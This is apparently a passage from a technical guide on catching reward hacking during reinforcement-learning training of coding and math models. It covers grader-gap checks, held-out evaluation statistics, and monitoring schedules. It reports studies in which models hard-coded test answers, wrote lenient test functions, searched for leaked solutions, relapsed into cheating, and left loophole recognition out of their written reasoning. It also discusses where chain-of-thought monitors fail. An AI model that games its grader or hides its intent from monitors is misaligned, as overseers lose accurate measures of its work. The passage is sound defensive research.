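Once the curves have separated, a developer can narrow down the cause by running four checks on both an early and a late checkpoint. The checks need the full text of the stored rollouts and their rewards. The developer should first remove any length penalties and partial credit from the reward, so that R is the share of responses the training grader accepts.

The first check is to regrade the stored training rollouts with the independent grader. This requires no new responses, and sampling settings cannot affect the result because both graders score the same text. If R − S has grown, the training grader is accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer correct ones. If R − S has stayed the same, the training grader's errors probably did not cause the separation, unless both graders make the same mistakes.

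Next, the developer scores the held-out answers with the training grader to get Q, as defined earlier. Comparing Q with H, the independent grader's score on the same answers, shows whether the two graders also disagree on new problems.

| Change in R − S (training problems) | Change in Q − H (held-out problems) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grew | Grew | The model has learned a trick, or an answer format, that works on new problems |
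| Grew | Steady | The disagreement is tied to particular training problems, for example through weak tests or wrong reference answers |
| Steady | Grew | One of the graders handles the held-out problems badly, for example because their answers take unusual forms |
| Steady | Steady | Overfitting, or a mismatch in how the two curves were measured |

The last row calls for the third check, matching the measurements, which takes more work than the first two because it requires new responses. The developer takes a fixed, unfiltered sample of training problems and has both the early and the late checkpoint answer these and the held-out problems with the same temperature, prompt, length limit and number of attempts. If the gap no longer grows between the two checkpoints, the original separation came from the measurement and the model doesn't need fixing. If it still grows, the model has improved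 more on the problems it trained on. That points to overfitting if both sets were drawn at random from one pool. Otherwise, the held-out problems may have been too hard, or too nearly solved already, to show the same gain. Testing the model on training problems with different numbers can help distinguish these explanations, because a model that has learned the method should still solve the altered problems.

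The fourth check is to read a sample of the responses on which the graders disagree, including those that only the independent grader accepts. R − S can grow because the model has found a loophole or because it has learned to use answer tags. In the first case, the late sample contains wrong answers that earned a reward, and the developer needs to fix the training grader. In the second, the early sample contains correct answers that earned nothing, and the late sample contains few disagreements. The reward then overstates how much the model has learned, but the model is not exploiting a loophole. The sample may also show that the independent grader is wrong, as it was for about half of the disputed programs in Zhang's main experiment. In that case, S and H are both too low, and the developer has to correct the independent grader and repeat the first two checks before drawing conclusions about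 the model.

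## What does independently graded accuracy fail to reveal?

A developer has no obvious reason to run those four checks unless the curves separate. But the curves can rise together while something is wrong, for example when both graders make the same mistake or the model cheats on only a few hard problems.

### Errors that both graders accept

Wrong programs that pass both graders do not show up in the grader gap. Language models that read code can catch some of them. In Zhang's test of such judges, GPT-5.6 ranked a correct program by a small model above a wrong one about 96% of the time, compared with 63% to 67% for a rule based only on program length. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored only 62% and 64% on programs they had written.

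A judge that weak would detect little of a rise in accepted errors, meaning wrong programs that pass the training tests. Suppose its ratings of correct and wrong programs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the threshold to reject 10% of correct programs. With a ranking accuracy of 62%, the judge would catch about 19% of the accepted errors. Now suppose the training tests accept 80% of rollouts throughout a run, while accepted errors rise from 10% to 20% of all rollouts. The true grader gap grows by 10 points, but the gap measured with this judge grows by only 1 point, from 9 to 10. A judge with a ranking accuracy of 89%, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro achieved on a small model's programs, would catch about 69% of the errors and show growth of about 6 points.

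Using a judge from a different model family would not have helped, since each judge did about as poorly on the other model's programs as on its own. Zhang also told the judges which model had written the code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro became slightly harsher on its own wrong programs when told, truthfully, that it had written them, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro showed no detectable change.

Even 62% may overstate how well the judges recognised errors. For 85% of DeepSeek's accepted errors and 78% of MiMo's, the sample contained no correct program for the same exercise. The judges may therefore have been recognising exercises with weak tests more than faulty programs. That would be of little use during training, when the model writes new programs for the same exercises.

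Hidden tests can miss the same faults as visible ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and let them read and edit the test files. The researchers withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. In three cases, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a program that used a shortcut instead of solving the problem in general, yet passed both the visible and the hidden tests. Both sets came from the same suite, which covered the possible inputs poorly. Splitting a suite at random catches programs that copy the visible answers, but not faults that the whole suite misses.

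### Cheating on a few hard problems

A model can cheat regularly on one kind of problem without changing an average much. In this invented example, both graders score the same 1,000 responses, one per problem, and the independent grader is always right.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on 980 ordinary problems | 588 | 686 |
| Correct answers on 20 hard problems | 6 | 1 |
| Accepted answers on the 20 hard problems | 6 | 20 |
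| Score from the training grader | 59.4% | 70.6% |
| Score from the independent grader | 59.4% | 68.7% |

Both scores rise by more than 9 points and end only 1.9 points apart. Yet the model now cheats on 19 of the 20 hard problems, five of which it used to solve. The 98 additional correct answers on ordinary problems outweigh that loss. A list of the responses on which the graders disagree would show the cheating more clearly than the averages do, provided the independent grader makes few mistakes. If it wrongly rejected 3% of correct programs, the list would mix the 19 cheating responses with about 21 honest ones.

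The agents in *EvilGenie* similarly hard-coded test answers at a much higher rate on problems with faulty tests. On 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, did so once, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so three times, and Google's Gemini CLI never did. On the other nine problems, some tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Codex's overall rate was therefore about 3%, but its rate on the faulty problems was 44%. Nine problems are too few for a precise estimate, and these cases partly reflect bad tests, since hard-coding was sometimes the only practical way to pass.

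Some attempts at cheating do not earn a reward. At least two of Claude's three hard-coded programs on the sound problems failed even the visible tests, because they covered only some of the cases. An outcome score does not distinguish such programs from ordinary failures. Gabor and colleagues also found less cheating in models that solved more of the benchmark, but could not rule out that these models cheat instead on problems harder than those tested.

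### When held-out problems leak their answers

Held-out accuracy can itself be too high if a model is able to find the answers in the test environment. Suppose a model can solve a share H of the problems and obtains the answer to a share ℓ of the rest. Its measured accuracy is then

H + ℓ(1 − H)

With H at 0.50 and ℓ at 0.40, the measured score is 0.70. If training makes the model better at finding leaked answers but not at solving problems, ℓ rises and so does held-out accuracy. A stricter grader does not help, because a copied solution is correct. If the training environment also leaks answers, the training reward, the regraded training score and held-out accuracy all rise together.

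Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, looked for this behaviour in eight models from five developers, using 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. On the ten tasks from two of the projects, FFmpeg and LLVM, such attempts appeared in 43 of the 80 model-task pairs. The two MiniMax models made them on nine of those ten tasks, and Kimi K2.7 on one. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately as a baseline, was flagged on one task out of 20.

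These rates count attempts, and no attempt raised a score, because Gui had removed the answers from the environment. The rates also depend on a broad definition. One task, a build failure, produced flags for every model, but Gui considers some of the flagged actions ordinary engineering, including the only ones by Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7. Gui chose the tasks for their difficulty, so the rates on routine work could be much lower.

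Gui argues that the models learned to search for answers during training, in environments that leaked them. The models kept searching in a sealed environment, which fits that explanation, but Gui did not observe any training, so it remains a conjecture.

Gui cites an analysis in which Cursor, a maker of coding tools, reported that one frontier model had recovered the existing fix in most of the tasks it resolved, and that its score fell substantially once the leaks were closed. A developer can make the same comparison by running an early and a late checkpoint in both an open and a sealed environment. If the late checkpoint's score falls much more than the early one's in the sealed environment, training has probably taught the model to look for answers. Some of the drop may have another cause, because blocking web access also removes documentation that a programmer could legitimately use.

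### What remains after the grader is fixed

Correcting the training grader can close the gap between training reward and independently graded accuracy without returning the model to its earlier state. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on competition problems. The reward came from an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes, and a complete suite served as the independent grader. At first the independent grader revealed the problem, as intended. The pass rate under the flawed tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate under the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

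The team also copied the model at about step 180, when it was cheating on 40% of problems, and continued training the copies with different rewards. When the complete tests determined the reward, cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and the share of honest solutions recovered towards 0.49. To anyone watching the two curves, the model would have looked repaired. After 80 steps, the team switched back to the flawed tests. Within 22 steps the model was again cheating on 25% of problems, a rate it had taken 164 steps to reach in the original run.

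During these runs, the team asked the model three questions about each of a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones: whether the program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole it used. Two other language models rated the answers. The share of programs on which the model did well on all three questions stayed at around 0.73 under the corrected reward. In a copy trained on random rewards, it fell from 0.74 to about 0.15, even though that copy also cheated rarely, at 4% to 7%.

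After the reward was corrected, the model may have retained knowledge of how to cheat more than an inclination to do so. A good code reviewer can also explain why a bad program passes a weak test, and a correct reward does not train a model to forget such knowledge. The rapid relapse is better evidence of a lasting inclination, but it may have a simpler explanation. If 3% of responses cheat, spread evenly over the problems, about one in five groups of eight contains a cheating response that GRPO can reinforce, whereas the original model first had to discover the loopholes. A cleaner comparison would use a model that had never been rewarded for cheating but had been fine-tuned to cheat 3% of the time. Whatever the cause, a developer who moves a model retrained on a corrected reward to another environment with similar flaws should expect cheating to return quickly.

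Performance on the questions also gave some warning before cheating became common. Beigi and colleagues compared checkpoints that were cheating on fewer than 5% of problems. Twenty steps later, the cheating rate was 5% for those that had done worst on the questions and 37% for those that had done best. However, the comparison did not control for training step. Checkpoints that did well on the questions probably came later in training, closer to when cheating rose sharply, which could account for part of the difference.

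Accuracy on programming problems also does not measure how the model behaves on other tasks. In the same experiment, checkpoints that were better at explaining the loopholes gave more misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to code (rank correlation 0.87). However, two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated even if they are unrelated. The team points out that the ability to explain loopholes rose about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did, which makes it a possible warning sign but does not show that one caused the other. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which studies models in four environments with deliberate loopholes, likewise concludes that standard performance monitoring can miss such risks.

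OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that adapts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. If the model expects a sound grader, its best strategy is to answer correctly, so it may be as accurate as a model that tries to solve the problem. The two models would behave differently only when the reward-seeking one believed that its grader had a flaw. According to OpenAI, training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader rewards, without special prompting.

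Small changes to the instructions can greatly affect such behaviour. *Truthgate* (2026) measured cheating by three Claude 5.5 models on programming tasks whose tests an honest solution could not pass. Adding any of four single-sentence notices to the instructions cut the Sonnet model's cheating by 64% to 95%, with no measurable loss of honest passes. A held-out score obtained with such a notice may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour without one, as with the inoculation prompts that Khalifa and colleagues used.

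### What do hidden tests add to a model judge?

*EvilGenie* compared hidden tests with language models that read each submitted program and looked for cheating. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating. *EvilGenie* reports "only minimal improvement" from adding the hidden tests.

The hidden tests also raised false alarms. Across all the problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were clear cases of cheating and three relied on shortcuts, but the other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual input. Gabor and colleagues still recommend hidden tests as a first filter that takes few resources, because on the sound problems, no clear case of cheating with a wrong program passed all the tests.

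The evidence for the judge's success comes from only 12 positive cases. People examined the 27 submissions that a detector had flagged or that otherwise looked suspicious, and spot-checked some of the rest. Any cheating that escaped both the detectors and the spot checks would have counted as honest, so the judge's true miss rate could be higher.

The problems were also short and self-contained. Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-5 on more complex tasks by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. GPT-5 cheated in 18 of 789 runs, and a judge missed 16.7% of the cheating runs and flagged 4.6% of the honest ones. At those rates, in 1,000 runs, the judge would catch about 19 of the 23 cheating runs and flag about 45 honest ones, so about seven in ten flagged runs would be honest.

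The judges in *EvilGenie* did much better than Zhang's because they had an easier task. A hard-coded answer is visible in a program's text, while an ordinary mistake may only show up when the program runs. Developers can therefore learn a lot about whether a model is cheating from a judge that reads the code, but they still need good tests to measure how often the model's programs are wrong.

Asking the model whether it cheated can also help. In every case of cheating that *Truthgate* recorded, the model admitted it when asked, although the models almost never mentioned it unprompted. Asking takes little effort, but it depends on the model answering honestly, and the result comes from three models by one developer.

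### Reading the model's reasoning

Another way to detect cheating is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Researchers at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker tried this in 2025 on an early version of one of the company's reasoning models. According to Gabor and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers used language models as monitors to judge both the final submissions and the written reasoning. They also warned that using a monitor to train the model could teach the model to hide its intentions. A monitor used this way is no longer independent, just as a second grader stops being independent once its verdicts enter the reward.

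Later evidence on this method is mixed. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in April 2025 that reasoning models "don't always accurately verbalize their reasoning". In October 2025, it described experiments in which monitoring both reasoning and outputs prevented the models available then from working on malicious tasks undetected. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of records of evasive behaviour that exploits blind spots in frontier monitoring systems.

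*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two stages at which chain-of-thought oversight can fail. The written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, or it may reflect that computation but the monitor may not understand the reasoning. Good results at one stage do not make up for poor results at the other.

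In Beigi's experiment, about a third of the loophole recognition that the model showed under direct questioning was missing from the reasoning it had written while solving the problems. That may overstate how much the model was concealing, because a question about loopholes can prompt a model to notice one it had not considered before. The team also found signs of this unwritten recognition in the model's internal activity, but they took those measurements while the model was reading the questions, so the results do not establish what it had recognised earlier.

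As training went on in that experiment, the model's reasoning contained more admissions that cheating programs were wrong. At step 40, it described 82% of a fixed set of these programs as correct solutions and 11% as wrong. By step 200, it described 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. A monitor that relied on admissions would therefore have missed most cases early in training, when a warning would have been most useful. The hidden-answer experiment by Wang and colleagues had a similar problem, because the model often wrote plausible working for an answer it had copied.

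Defenders of outcome grading can reply that it does not need readable reasoning. A program passes or fails a test regardless of whether the model explained its approach honestly, falsely or not at all. Outcome grading also measures how much accuracy was lost. In Beigi's main run, accuracy fell 37 points, from a peak of 0.49 to 0.12. The share of responses that a monitor flags cannot replace this measurement, because a model can misbehave and still produce a correct answer. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini once altered the testing script, which the team counted as reward hacking, but the program it submitted was correct.

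This reply is convincing when the harm is wrong answers and the tests are good enough to catch them. It does not help when a model has copied a correct solution from its environment. A developer then needs a record of the model's actions, as in Gui's study, to find out where the answer came from, because the model's written reasoning may not mention the source.

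## How many problems must be graded, how often, and at what cost?

The held-out accuracy curve is useful only if its random error is smaller than the changes a developer wants to detect. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when Verma expanded it from 36 samples to 500. Larger and more frequent evaluations cost more, so a developer has to decide how to split the budget between size and frequency.

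### How precise is one score?

If a model gives one answer to each of n problems and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar problems. It is 9 points for a model that scores 50% on the 30 problems of one year's AIME. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 32% to 68%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many problems. At the same 50% accuracy, it is 8 points with 36 problems and 2 points with 500.

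For 96 problems and an accuracy of 67%, the formula for right-or-wrong scores gives an error of 5 points. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports an error of only 1.8 points for a score of 0.667 on 96 held-out cases. The error is smaller because the paper's grader gives partial credit, and scores spread between 0 and 1 vary less than scores that are always 0 or 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, and warns that the right-or-wrong formula overstates the error for fractional scores.

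During training, *Optimistic Verifiers* evaluated on only 8 held-out cases at a time. If those scores varied as much as the final ones, each evaluation had an error of about 6 points. The true score fell by roughly that much over the whole run, so the held-out evaluations could easily have missed the decline. The exact grader showed the decline much more clearly because it scored every training rollout.

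### More answers or more problems?

A common way to steady a score is to sample several answers to each problem. Miller shows why this helps only partly. The error has two sources: a different set of problems might have been harder or easier, and the model might have answered the same problems differently. With K answers per problem, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

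(V + W/K)/n

where V measures how much the model's success rate varies between problems, and W is the average variance of a single answer. Extra answers reduce only the second term.

In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Four answers per problem then halve the variance, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. For 30 problems, the standard error falls from 9.1 points with one answer per problem to 6.5 with four and 5.4 with 32, the number Huang and colleagues used for AIME. More answers to the same 30 problems cannot bring it below 5.3. One answer to each of 120 different problems requires the same number of answers as four to each of 30, and reduces the standard error to 4.6 points.

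Repeated grading has the same limit in a real experiment. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on code and tested it four times on the 164 HumanEval+ exercises at each checkpoint. At step 100, the model solved 65.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If that is the spread between rounds, averaging four rounds reduces the error from this variation to about 1.2 points. But the formula for a single round gives a total standard error of 3.7 points, so the choice of exercises contributes about 2.9 points, which would remain after any number of rounds. The split is rough because four rounds give only a crude estimate of the spread.

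Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce the noise. In an example with true-or-false questions, always choosing the more likely answer removes W but triples V, and it also changes the behavior being tested.

### Comparing checkpoints on the same problems

A developer watching a run mostly wants to know whether accuracy has changed between two checkpoints. If both answer the same problems, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so its effect on the difference largely cancels out. Miller recommends calculating the difference in score on each problem and taking the standard error of those differences.

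The table below gives standard errors, in points, for an invented case with 500 problems. Success rates on individual problems are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two checkpoints' rates have a correlation of 0.9 across problems.

| Answers per problem | One score | Change, different problems | Change, same problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

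Repeated sampling therefore helps more when comparing checkpoints than when measuring one. Going from 4 to 16 answers per problem barely reduces the standard error of a single checkpoint's score, but it cuts the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints on the same problems by more than a third. With four answers per problem, a 3-point drop between checkpoints is about two standard errors, enough to justify a closer look.

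### Finding accepted errors

Measuring the grader gap takes fewer responses because both graders score the same ones. Suppose a developer regrades 1,000 stored rollouts and finds that the training grader wrongly accepted 5% and wrongly rejected none. The standard error of the gap is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.7 points. If the graders had instead scored separate sets of 1,000, with the training grader accepting 80% and the independent grader 75%, the standard error of the same 5-point gap would be 1.9 points. At 0.7 points per check, a rise from 5% to 8% between two checks would be clearly distinguishable from sampling noise.

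These figures assume that each of the 1,000 rollouts comes from a different problem. GRPO generates several responses to each problem, and a weak test may pass the same mistake in all of them. With m rollouts per problem and a correlation of r between their errors, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For eight rollouts and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 4.5, and the error in the estimate rises from 0.7 points to 1.5. This clustering explains the wide interval in Zhang's review of disputed programs, which extended about 12 points either side of the estimate, compared with about 2 if the programs had been treated as independent.

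Miller found a similar effect in ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the clustering of questions by passage tripled the standard error. Near-duplicate problems in a held-out set also increase the standard error, and copies shared between the training and held-out sets hide overfitting. Ma and colleagues kept near-duplicates on the same side of the split when they divided their collection of Dafny programs.

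Sometimes a developer only wants to know whether accepted errors occur at all. If a share q of accepted responses is wrong, an audit of n of them finds at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of accepted responses are wrong (q = 1%), an audit of 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one error, and an audit of 300 has a 95% chance. Finding no errors in 300 therefore suggests that q is below about 1%. Ruling out a q of 0.1% with the same confidence requires auditing about 3,000 accepted responses.

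That calculation assumes the independent grader makes no mistakes. If it catches only 30% of wrong responses, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 drops from 95% to 59%. If it also rejects 1% of correct responses, it will flag about three of 300 even when the training grader has made no errors. Someone has to read the flagged responses before either result is very informative.

### What does the grading cost?

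An illustrative run with the batch size from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) samples eight responses to each of 128 problems, or 1,024 responses per step. Evaluating the model on 500 held-out problems with four responses each takes 2,000 responses, about as much generation as two training steps. Evaluating every 20 steps adds about 10% to the run's generation, every 50 steps about 4%, and every 100 steps about 2%.

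Evaluation's share of the total compute is smaller, because a training step also updates the weights. But evaluation answers may be longer. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens in training and 32,000 in evaluation.

Regrading stored rollouts requires no new generation, so the only cost is the grading. That cost is usually small for an exact program or a modest set of extra tests, but for a language model it depends on the model. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues found that grading 1,000 medical answers can cost less than a dollar or more than $130. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports that renting compute for one full training run costs $120 to $140, so grading 1,000 responses once with the expensive grader could cost as much as the training. Grading a short mathematical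 answer should cost much less than applying a medical rubric, but a small team would still want to use its best grader sparingly.

### What have published runs done?

Practice varies widely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the largest study here, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods. It held out 1,000 random problems from its pool of mathematics problems and sampled 16 answers to each every 100 steps. Its basic setup generated 768 responses per training step, so the evaluations added about 21% to the number of responses generated. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a model for science and mathematics questions over about 6,000 steps, evaluated every 50 steps and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy.

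| Run | When | What was graded | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Each saved checkpoint | New answers to 1,000 training problems | GPT-4o |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | Every step | All training rollouts | Exact program |
| Khatri and colleagues | Every 100 steps | 1,000 held-out problems, 16 answers each | Same reward as in training |
| *Aryabhata 2* | Every 50 steps | Held-out questions, 4 answers each | Correctness of the answer |
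| *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* | Every 100 steps for most late checkpoints | 542 held-out exercises, 4 answers each | Original and extra tests |
| *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* | Every 10 steps | 51,713 benchmark questions | Benchmark scoring |

Only the first two rows measure a grader gap on training problems. The search-agent team chose the most expensive evaluation relative to the size of its runs. Evaluating all 31 checkpoints of a full-length run takes 1.6 million answers.

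Khatri and colleagues had a different purpose from detecting errors. They wanted to predict how far a training method would improve with more computing, and they fitted the validation reward with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting reward, A is the reward at which the curve flattens, C_mid is the compute at which half of the gain has been reached, and B is the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the next 50,000.

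The same approach might help with monitoring. A fit combines many evaluations, so it is less noisy than a comparison between two of them, and a run that falls clearly below its own forecast is worth investigating. Khatri's curve could not be used for this because its scores come from the training grader. The fit would need scores from an independent grader.

### How quickly can a run go wrong?

How often to check depends on how fast hacking can spread, which is hard to know in advance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. In most runs, the prompt told the model that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, but did not show the function. The model could earn full reward by solving the problem or by hacking, which meant writing its own lenient version of the tests. The paper defines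 the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

Onset varied considerably between runs that differed only by chance. For each of eight training recipes, the team ran a 4-billion-parameter model ten times, split the runs into two groups of five, and compared the median onsets. Over many such splits, one group's median differed from the other's by an average of 23.5%. That figure probably understates the variation, because one recipe showed a difference of exactly zero, most likely because its runs seldom reached the halfway mark and were assigned the final step as their onset. The average over the other seven is 27%, with individual recipes ranging from 9% to 45%. Onsets from single runs will usually vary more than medians of five.

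A developer whose last run started reward hacking at step 200 therefore can't safely wait until step 180 to start checking. Changes to the training recipe also affect when hacking starts. It tended to start earlier with more rollouts per problem and when easy problems came first. A higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably mean an earlier start.

SimHack is a simulator for forecasting the onset. It learns from complete runs how rewarding a behaviour on one problem changes behaviour on the others, then simulates a new training recipe many times without training a model. Trained on ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error of estimates from five real runs. The early end of the range matters more for scheduling checks, because a developer wants to start checking before even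 an unusually early onset. At the 20th percentile, the simulator barely beat five real runs, with a loss of 7.9% against 8.3%.

The forecast also takes more compute than its ten small runs, which used about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. Before training, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems to measure the model's behaviour. That is about a million responses, as many as 17 average runs in their dataset generated. A team comparing dozens of recipes can spread this compute over all of them, but a team planning one run would do better to use it to check that run.

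### From the interval to the alarm

If trouble starts at a random moment between two checks, the next check comes half an interval later on average and a full interval later at worst. Waiting for a second bad reading to confirm the first adds another interval. With checks every 100 steps, confirmation would come on average 150 steps after the trouble starts, and at most 200. The runs in the SimHack dataset lasted only about 230 steps on average.

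How much of that delay a developer can tolerate depends on how fast the cheating takes over. Suppose the log-odds of cheating, the quantity in Moya's formula, rise at a constant rate, and the share of cheating responses takes 60 steps to go from 1% to 50%. It passes 5% after about 22 steps, which leaves 38 steps in which the cheating is common enough to measure but not yet dominant. Checks every 10 steps would fall inside that window at least three times, while checks every 50 steps could miss it. Some takeovers are faster, as in the hidden-answer experiment by Wang and colleagues. Others are slow enough for almost any schedule to catch, as in a run where Verma saw the reward climb for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

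Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If a developer makes 50 independent checks and reacts to any reading more than two standard errors above normal, a healthy run has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to three standard errors reduces that to about 7%. Requiring two consecutive readings above two standard errors reduces it to about 3% but delays the alarm by one interval, which is a short wait if checks run every 10 steps.

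### Using up a held-out set

A held-out score that influences decisions gradually stops being an independent measurement. The simplest case is choosing the checkpoint with the highest score. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each evaluation has the kind of noise assumed in the table of 500 problems. With 500 problems and four answers per problem, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 2 points too high on average. With 30 problems, it will be about 14 points too high on average with one answer per problem, and about 4 points too high with 32.

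All 20 checkpoints in that example are equally good, so the choice doesn't harm the model, but the reported number is wrong. A long plateau creates nearly the same situation. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, training accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.54 from about step 150, and the team chose the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, from step 460. Luck probably plays a large part in which checkpoint scores best on a plateau like that. Stopping a run when held-out accuracy peaks creates the same bias, because the peak is partly due to luck.

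The search-agent team had no separate validation set and reported each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmark suite it had used to select that checkpoint. With 51,713 questions, sampling noise should be small, although the team weighted its seven benchmarks equally, so the smallest counts as much as the largest. Because longer runs have more checkpoints, and so more chances at a high score, the team compared runs using only checkpoints up to step 180, which every run had reached.

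Held-out problems also lose independence in a less obvious way as a developer reuses them over many runs. The developer looks at the held-out results, changes the learning rate, the prompt or the mix of training problems, keeps what helped, and tries again. Each decision carries a little information about the held-out problems into the next run, even though the model never trains on them. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) studies the general problem of analyses that depend on the results of earlier ones.

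*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a *reusable holdout*. The analyst may do anything with the training data but can consult the held-out set only through an algorithm that limits what it reveals. One version compares the training and held-out results, returns the training result if the two roughly agree, and otherwise returns the held-out result with random noise added. The analyst learns little about the held-out set except when a finding has failed to generalise, and so has little to overfit to. This protection is limited because the number of bad hypotheses such a set can handle grows with the square of its size, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018). That paper's own method reveals even less, answering each question only with yes or no.

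Few developers would want to replace their main curve with a noisy answer, but they can apply the same principle by keeping two held-out sets. They can use the first freely to monitor runs, choose checkpoints and adjust settings, and reserve the second for a few decisions fixed in advance, such as whether the final model beats the previous one by at least 2 points. If both sets came from the same pool and accuracy has risen much more on the first, the developer has probably tuned the training to that set.

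If the independent grader overrates a certain style of answer, choosing checkpoints by its score favours that style, and the same grader will overrate it on a second, reserved set of problems too. The final evaluation should therefore include some answers graded by people or by a different method.

### A possible schedule

The proposed schedule below is based on this arithmetic and has not been tested. It assumes a run of 500 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step, and a second grader cheap enough to use routinely.

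| When | What to do | Extra generation |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Store each rollout with its problem and reward | None |
| Every 10 steps | Regrade 1,000 stored rollouts from different problems and read some of the disagreements | None |
| At the start, every 20 steps up to step 100, then every 50 | Grade four answers to each of 500 held-out problems, always the same ones | 28,000 responses (5.5%) |
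| After two high readings of the grader gap, or a clear fall in held-out accuracy | Regrade the steps in between, save a checkpoint, and look for the cause before continuing | Depends on the cause |
| Once, at the end | Grade the chosen and the last checkpoint on 1,000 reserved problems, four answers each, with people checking a sample | 8,000 responses (1.6%) |

Ten steps of this run cover 1,280 problems, so the regrading can use one rollout from each of 1,000 problems and avoid most of the clustering. The held-out evaluations are more frequent early on because the model changes fastest then. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, training accuracy rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps. Grading the last checkpoint as well as the chosen one would reveal a late collapse like the one in Huang's run, which was not visible in a table of best scores.

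If the second grader is expensive, the developer can have it check 300 accepted responses every 10 steps instead of 1,000 rollouts. If 1% of accepted responses were wrong, each check would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, though it would measure changes in the error rate less precisely. If generation is the main expense, the developer can save by running held-out evaluations less often, since regrading requires no extra generation. Running them all every 100 steps, with one more at the start, would cut their cost from 5.5% to 2.3%. The developer would then detect overfitting later, but could still catch a growing grader gap within a few dozen steps.
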